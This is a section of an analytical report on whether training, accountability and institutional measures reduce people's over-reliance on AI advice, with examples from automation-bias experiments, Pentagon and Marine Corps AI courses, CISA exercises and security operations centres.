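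In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The second group had also checked the system more often while everything appeared normal. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Three faults later, the aid missed another. This time 22% of the students without the special training overlooked it, and again 18% of those with it. The first group had apparently learned almost as much from a single real failure as the second had from the training. The training was valuable because its students learned from a harmless failure. A SOC that learns the same lesson from a real missed intrusion may lose its customer database.

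The practice did not reduce errors of commission. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for missed faults. People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable and go on trusting the others. This is sensible if the others are reliable, but it means training has to include every kind of failure that matters.

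People can also check an aid's advice and still miss its errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a newer version of the same simulation. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the data contradicted the aid, but those who missed it did not. The researchers suspect that many of the students who missed it looked at the numbers without taking them in.

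This is a problem for any manager who judges vigilance from logs. A record that an analyst opened the evidence behind all 40 alerts on his shift does not prove that he considered it. People can easily learn to click through the required pages, so exercises should test whether they reach the right verdict.

In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 students work with the aid for up to two hours. They compared students who had seen it fail at the start with students who had not. Failures had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. This is encouraging for training, but two hours is much shorter than the months of routine work over which soldiers and analysts get used to a reliable system.

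### Courses in AI literacy

General teaching about AI has worked less well. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* reports that a brief lesson did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong answers, but led them to reject more of the right ones.

Such a lesson does more harm when the system is more accurate. If advice is right 90 times in 100 and the lesson leads people to reject an extra 10% of it, right or wrong, they avoid one mistake and lose nine correct answers. The two-minute lesson also made people more cautious, which helped the officials because almost all of them were too certain, but more caution doesn't help someone who already rejects too much advice.

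Longer courses do not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious errors inserted. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, it scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%.

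The trial cannsupport Patel's conclusion that this is a matter of how the brain works rather than "an education problem", because every physician in it had taken the course. Without an untrained group, nobody can tell whether the course made no difference or prevented an even larger drop. The trial does show that professionals were still vulnerable in their own field after 20 hours of training, so a ministry should not treat a completed AI course as proof that an official can safely work without a second check.

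AI literacy may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people using AI scored three points better on a task than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers measured existing knowledge rather than teaching anyone, so the finding does not show that courses cause overconfidence. It does suggest that course evaluations should never rely on graduates' reported confidence.

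### Making people answer for their accuracy

Some experiments support the idea that accountability can make people careful without any training. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Wilkins, in a 2019 thesis, cites an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as evidence that accountability improves performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

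By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some professional pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that the feeling caused the checking.

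The difference may arise because pilots already answer to their airline and passengers for their mistakes, so a researcher's request that they do so adds little. Students in a laboratory usually answer to nobody. Security officials are more like the pilots in this respect, so threatening a CISO or an intelligence analyst with further consequences may achieve less than the student experiments suggest.

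What people are accountable for probably matters too. An analyst whose manager counts closed alerts is accountable for speed, and accepting the AI's verdict is the fastest way to close one. Among Skitka's 80 students, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This evidence is indirect, and because the students answered that question afterwards, some may have been explaining their mistakes.

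Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing signals that had not appeared but would have fitted the situation. An officer who tells an inquiry what the screen showed before a strike may likewise be sincere but wrong, so accountability depends on logs as well as testimony.

### Which errors training reduces, and for how long

Randomised experiments support some kinds of training, but each for a narrow purpose and over a short time.

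| Training | What improved | What did not | When researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on overconfidence (Friedman) | Calibration of one's own judgement | No test with AI advice | Within minutes |
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | Errors of commission, by about a third | Errors of omission | Same session |
| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Errors of omission, at the first miss | Errors of commission | Same day |
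| Brief AI literacy lesson | Nothing that the study measured | Over-reliance, while under-reliance grew | Short term |

Adversarial questioning may belong on this list if another study replicates the dissertation's result. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is consistent with the table if "prevented" means eliminated, because many errors remained even after the successful lessons. Organisations that want fewer errors still have a reason to train people, but they also need the changes to how advice appears on screen and an independent checker.

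The evidence best supports training that explains both kinds of error and then lets people practise with a system that fails in all the ways they might encounter at work. How often to repeat the training is unknown, because none of these experiments followed people for months while they used a system that was nearly always right.

A group of security operations centers could test failure practice by randomly assigning analysts to it or to an ordinary lecture, then planting alerts that the AI has misjudged in their queues after a week and again after three months. With one planted alert per analyst, the trial would need about 85 analysts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 43% in the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept, which is the drop that the lesson on automation bias produced in students. Planting several alerts per analyst would reduce the number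 of analysts needed. Armed forces could run the same trial more easily, because they already put thousands of people through identical courses and decide who attends which one.

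## Courses, exercises and workforce standards

The armed forces and security agencies are already training large numbers of people to use AI, but mostly without such trials. Their public figures usually show how many people signed up or finished. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training, proposed in 1959 a way of sorting stronger evidence about a course into four levels:

- **Reaction:** whether participants liked the course and thought it useful
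- **Learning:** whether they know or can do more at the end of it
- **Behaviour:** whether they work differently when they are back in their jobs
- **Results:** whether the organisation does better because of it

Suppose a security operations centre (SOC) runs a course on checking AI verdicts. A feedback form would measure analysts' reaction to the course. Having them judge 20 verdicts beforehand and another 20 afterwards would measure learning. To measure behaviour, the manager could plant wrong verdicts in the analysts' ordinary queue three months later and see whether they catch them. To measure results, the manager would need to show that the SOC missed fewer intrusions than similar SOCs without the course. This is hard to establish because intrusions are rare and many other things affect how many are missed.

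Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The physicians presumably learned something from their 20 hours of AI literacy training, but wrong advice from ChatGPT still lowered their scores. In most of the experiments on training against automation bias, researchers tested people on the same day they were trained, so they measured learning.

### The Pentagon's chatbot courses

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. Defense Secretary Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately. Staff interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), most of them anonymous, said it had arrived without formal training. One defence official said that the software appeared to draw on saved copies of web pages unless the user turned this off, and that the average user would not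 know to look for the setting. The official seemed to prefer the department's older AI tools and may have judged GenAI.mil harshly, but someone who doesn't know that an answer came from the web cannot check its source.

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, promised free training that would "build confidence in using AI". Confidence is a doubtful aim, because in the Wharton experiments access to a chatbot made people more confident even though about half of its answers were wrong.

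Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that by June 2026, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil and 50,000 had signed up for training, with others on a waiting list (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). That is about one sign-up for every 30 users. The share with some training may be higher, because the armed services also run their own courses, but the waiting list suggests that the department gave people the tool faster than it could train them.

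Google, which supplies one of the chatbots, helps to teach the courses through regular sessions and office hours that Google Cloud hosts with the Pentagon's AI office. Google's staff know the product well, but the company also benefits when people use it more. The sessions vary in length. A comparable class that Google's experts taught to civilian medical researchers, NIH's *Gemini for Government 101* (2026), took 90 minutes.

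Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop at an Air Force base in Oklahoma in July 2026. Participants learned to write better prompts and saw how to build an "agent", here an assistant that answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. They also learned to use a research tool that cites the passage behind each answer, which makes its claims easier to check but doesn't make it easier to notice what it has left out. The instructors emphasised that members remain accountable for verifying what the AI produces.

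The workshop's message about verification was correct but probably too weak. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who had learned that they must verify every instruction still followed 55% of the wrong ones. Practice with wrong answers would be a natural addition. Highland's evidence for the workshop's success is a full room and a lieutenant who expected to save time, which shows how participants reacted.

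A course could also settle which tasks are suitable for a chatbot. Soldiers asked DefenseScoop whether they should use it to assess the risks of a rifle range or the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if a mistake hurt someone. Michael said in June that the department's policies were clear, and compared them to the rules for using a web browser. That comparison covers only misuse, such as forbidden searches, but the soldiers wanted to know when the answer to a permitted question was good enough to act on.

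Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can get "a first, second and third opinion" now that ChatGPT and Grok are available beside Google's Gemini. This is useful when the answers differ, because the user then knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In the quiz experiment, people were misled far more often when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. A course could easily demonstrate this by showing participants a question that all three chatbots get wrong.

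The U.S. Marine Corps order *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to take a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026. The course covers basic concepts and practical uses, and aims to build awareness rather than technical skill. Recruits who join later have 12 months after their entry-level training to complete it, and nobody has to repeat it. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 financial year.

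At 45 minutes each, roughly 200,000 Marines would spend 150,000 hours on the course, about as much time as 75 people work full-time in a year. That would be worthwhile if the course prevented serious mistakes. But the Corps describes the desired outcome as "intrinsic motivation" to continue "risk-informed experimentation" with AI and so work faster. A Marine could achieve that without getting better at recognising a wrong answer. The order requires units to record who has completed the course, which does not measure even the first of Kirkpatrick's levels.

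### AI in compulsory cybersecurity training

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), part of the annual US defence law, also requires the Pentagon to add content on the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence" to a course its staff already had to take. The deadline is 18 December 2026. The law does not specify how long the new content must be or require a test. The quoted phrase could cover secrets pasted into a public chatbot or intruders who manipulate an AI assistant, but it does not clearly include the ordinary case in which nobody attacks the AI and its advice is wrong.

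Many troops will also see the new content late. The main course, the Cyber Awareness Challenge, used to be annual. A U.S. Navy order, *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026), now requires sailors to take it when they first get network access and every three years after, while civilian employees and contractors still take it every year. If the department adds the AI content only at the deadline, a sailor who completes the old version on 1 December 2026 need not see it until December 2029, when chatbots will have changed a great deal.

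One argument for the cut comes from Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, who said the Army had found no difference in cybersecurity outcomes between the annual course and less burdensome ways of raising awareness (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy*). This is the only claim anyone has made about these programmes' results, the highest level in Kirkpatrick's model, and DefenseScoop reports no data to support it. If it is true, adding a few slides on AI to the same course may achieve little, however often people take it.

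The Pentagon's chief information security officer, Aaron Bishop, said that commanders would adapt training to their units' needs. That could work better than a single course for everyone, since a unit that uses AI to sort alerts needs different practice from one that uses it to write job descriptions. But commanders would need to know how the tools fail and have someone who can teach their units about those failures.

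### CISA's tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary crisis without touching real systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the federal government's first one on AI with private companies on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts attended, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), including staff from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Potomac Officers Club reported that the exercise lasted four hours.

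The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked through what each organisation would tell the others and how they would respond together. CISA intended the exercise to support a playbook for such incidents. That September, CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco, about an incident in the financial sector. It published the playbook in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA does with that information.

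A joint exercise suits this problem because an organisation cannot practise sharing information by itself. If a bank discovers that someone has tampered with its AI model, the model's developer may need to warn other customers before the bank has finished its investigation. Lawyers and engineers who have never discussed this could lose a day deciding what they may disclose. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from an ordinary hack.

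The exercise produced a document, which doesn't show that people will act differently. CISA could test behaviour by running a similar scenario a year later and timing how long companies take to send the first useful warning. It could compare companies that took part in the first exercise with similar ones that did not. Keen companies are more likely to volunteer, so inviting companies at random would make the comparison fairer.

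These exercises were about attacks on AI and did not test how far people trust its advice, but organisers could easily use the same format to do so. They could give a SOC team a convincing AI summary that wrongly attributes suspicious traffic to a harmless software update, and record whether anybody asks to see the logs. For ministers, they could leave an important cable out of a chatbot's summary. Running the exercise twice, once with sound advice, would also show whether participants had become too suspicious.

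### Workforce standards in the United States and Europe

Employers and colleges need some agreement on what a security analyst should be able to do. In the United States they can use the NICE framework, which the standards institute NIST publishes free of charge. It lists the tasks in cybersecurity jobs and the knowledge and skills each task requires. The framework is a reference document, not a course, but a college might build a course from it, or a manager might use it to write a job advertisement.

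Prebil (2024), an analyst in the NICE programme, described two planned additions on AI, one about securing AI systems and the other about using AI across different kinds of cybersecurity work. The second is more relevant to the problem of trusting advice, because it would apply to an analyst who regularly reads a model's output but never builds or defends one.

The first addition was a "competency area" called AI Security. In version 2.0.0 of the framework, as CISA reproduces it, the area covered protecting AI from attack, keeping it contained and countering malicious uses of it. An analyst could learn all of this without learning to question the advice of an AI triage assistant. In version 2.1.0, NIST broadened the description to the foundations for understanding how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, including the risks and opportunities, and added a list of knowledge and skills. NIST's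 *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) followed in April, so an employer comparing two courses should check which version each one uses.

The European counterpart is the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in September 2022. It lists the tasks, skills and knowledge for 12 typical roles, including the CISO and the incident responder. The 2022 edition came out two months before ChatGPT and has no separate role for AI. Its list of roles is easier for a small company to use than NICE's many detailed statements, but a company that follows it has to decide for itself what an incident responder should know about AI advice.

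A workforce standard helps only if someone turns it into a test. Almost any candidate would meet the standard "understands the limitations of AI". Colleges can teach and employers can check a more specific standard, such as "can identify at least eight of ten AI verdicts that the logs contradict, while accepting at least 36 of 40 that the logs support". The second requirement is needed because a candidate could meet the first by rejecting every verdict.

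### Training for officials and diplomats

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed its voluntary commitments. Under one of them, countries should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

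The declaration's clause has a better aim than the Marine Corps' motivation to experiment, because it concerns judgement. It also covers both the operator and the commander who approves a system's use. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the clause sets no minimum hours, test or duty to report, so a government could claim that a 45-minute course complies. It is also unclear whether the clause covers a foreign minister who reads an AI-written estimate, since she may not think of a chatbot as a military capability that she uses.

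The United Nations offers training on the international politics of AI. Its disarmament office and the Swedish research institute SIPRI held an EU-funded two-day workshop in Malmö in November 2023, where about two dozen science and engineering students discussed how civilian AI research could endanger international security. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has also run a fellowship on AI for women diplomats. Such programmes can help small countries take part in negotiations, since their delegations may include nobody who understands the technology.

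A diplomat can learn to negotiate about military AI without learning to check AI advice, so checking would need its own exercise. Ten diplomats might each read a set of cables and then a chatbot's summary of them. One summary in five would omit a fact that changes the conclusion. The trainers could count the omissions the diplomats found and repeat the exercise with new cables after six months. The results would give evidence of learning and show how long it lasted.

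### How far the evidence reaches

| Programme | Who takes part | Time | Published evidence | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil training | Pentagon military and civilian staff | Varies | Sign-ups, full rooms, favourable comments | Reaction |
| Marine Corps basic course | All Marines | 45 minutes, once | Completion records | None |
| Cyber Awareness Challenge | Troops every three years, civilians and contractors yearly | Varies | Army official's claim of no difference in outcomes | Results, but without data |
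| First CISA exercise | More than 50 AI experts | Four hours | Participants' comments and a playbook | Reaction |
| NICE and the European framework | Employers and trainers | None set | Lists of skills | Does not apply |
| UN and SIPRI workshop in Malmö | About two dozen students | Two days | Attendance | None |

None of these programmes has published evidence that its graduates handle wrong AI advice better than anyone else, though the institutions may hold better, unpublished evidence. Online courses often end with a quiz, which could measure learning if participants took a similar one beforehand.

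The Pentagon could cheaply test whether its training helps people spot wrong chatbot answers, because it has a waiting list. If it offered the next places by lottery, the winners and those still waiting would be similar on average. A month later, both groups could check the same ten chatbot answers, some of them wrong. Everyone on the list wanted training, so the result might not apply to reluctant staff, but it would be much better evidence than a count of sign-ups.

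### What an institution needs besides courses

**Time to check.** Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would normally take 200 hours of staff time and that AI could draft in five. Suppose the report contains 100 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to check. That adds about 17 hours, so the department would still save almost 90% of the time. Checking is therefore practical here if managers allow 22 hours instead of five, but it is harder if they have already cut the staff. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports findings by Congress's auditors that the Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 and did not consistently analyse the effect on readiness. The Pentagon lost a far larger share of its specialist posts in preventing civilian harm.

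Some failures come from unconnected records, which training can't fix. An analyst's remark about the Minab site never reached the targeting database, and better training would not have helped that analyst. The same thing can happen in a security operations center when an analyst learns that a server belongs to a new supplier and writes it in a chat message, where neither the AI assistant nor the next shift will find it. Institutions can test for this problem by entering a harmless correction in one system and checking whether it reaches the people who need it.

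**Authority to refuse.** One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use GenAI.mil until he had specific guidance. He could refuse because nobody was forcing him to use it. An analyst who must clear 300 alerts in a shift has less freedom, even if her contract lets her override every verdict. Managers can check whether staff really have the authority to refuse by looking at what happened to the last few people who delayed an action because they doubted the software.

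*Embedding Governance in AI Security Culture*, a preprint on public administration and higher education, supports the idea that freedom to contest an AI's output matters. It combines interviews, surveys and experiments to describe an "AI security culture" with five parts, including whether staff feel safe using that freedom and whether they know who is accountable for what. In its statistical model, a stronger culture goes with better awareness of cyber threats, which goes with better-calibrated trust and better decisions.

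The surveys are weak evidence for that order of causes. People who are happy at work may rate both their employer's culture and their own judgement favourably, and good decisions may create a healthy culture as easily as the reverse. The preprint's experiments are more informative. Reminding people that they were accountable reduced errors in how they relied on AI, which fits some of the student experiments on accountability but not the one with professional pilots. Richer explanations improved accuracy, although other researchers found that explanations can increase over-reliance. A ministry could reasonably use the five parts as questions for its staff, but a high score would not prove that its decisions are sound.

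**Independent testers.** A system's buyers and sellers have reasons to think well of it, so someone else should measure how often it is wrong and how often users notice. In May 2025, Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons and equipment. Internal watchdogs still do some of this work. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) lists a February 2026 joint evaluation of how one intelligence agency has integrated Maven, but the report is classified. Secret findings can improve a system, but teachers of ordinary courses cannot use them to show students how it fails.

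### Whether automation removes the practice that forms experts

Junior SOC analysts usually start with routine alerts and learn to recognise attacks by seeing many alerts that turn out to be harmless. If AI takes over those alerts, a SOC may save money now but in ten years have nobody able to check the AI. Military staff have the same worry, and some told DefenseScoop that troops might never learn to write or do administrative work themselves. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, wants to automate much of this work but warns that going too far would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of accountability.

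Experts could lose skills they no longer use, and beginners could fail to acquire them. The studies of doctors using AI to find tumours and of people using chatbots to judge news headlines give some direct evidence of the first risk, but neither study involved security staff.

There is less evidence about beginners. In a 2025 survey of 436 security professionals by ISC2, their professional association, 52% expected AI to reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% expected it to create new junior roles or increase demand. The survey measured expectations about jobs, not skills. The analysts in the university trial of the Companion had learned the work before the assistant existed, so the trial cannot show how well a beginner would have done.

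However, much of the work that automation removes, such as copying values between browser tabs, teaches beginners little after the first week. Filtering can also show them more real attacks. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 daily alerts were real, so an analyst who checks 48 unfiltered alerts in a shift would see a real attack about once every ten shifts. If she checked only alerts that the AI had flagged, she would see about four per shift. AI can also suggest things that a beginner would miss. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that AI had helped him write procedures covering points he had not considered, although he stressed the need to check them.

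But an analyst also needs to know what is normal on her own network, as the university's analysts did. A beginner who saw only the alerts that looked most like attacks might take longer to learn what is normal there.

Any shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a SOC loses two senior analysts a year, and one junior in three becomes a senior analyst after four years. The SOC must hire six juniors a year to replace the seniors it loses. If AI lets it hire only three, promotions will stay at two a year for four years and then fall to one. By then, the manager who recorded the savings may have left.

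A SOC could give analysts some unaided practice while keeping the AI tool. If analysts worked on a random tenth of the 219 flagged alerts without seeing the AI's findings, and each alert took five minutes longer, this would add less than two hours of work a day across the whole team. Their unaided verdicts would also show whether their skills were declining, and beginners could compare their reasoning with the AI's afterwards.

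AI might eventually do some of the teaching. *Using AI Coaching to Improve Cybersecurity Decision-Making* (Hadjiloizou, Treur and Roelofsma, 2026) compares two simulations of how a government decides on cyber threats and surveillance under changing public pressure. In one, people decided alone. In the other, an AI coach advised them, but they still made the decision. Coaching made the decisions more consistent and, by the model's measures, better.

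No people took part in either simulation. Such a model works out the consequences of the influences its designers build into it, so it cannot show whether a real official would listen to a coach, learn from it or come to depend on it. Greater consistency also has a drawback, because a coach with a blind spot could lead every official to make the same mistake. The simulation suggests an experiment in which researchers give one group of junior analysts an AI that states its verdict and another group an AI that only asks questions about the analysts' own verdicts. After three months, they would take both AIs away and see which group finds more planted attacks.
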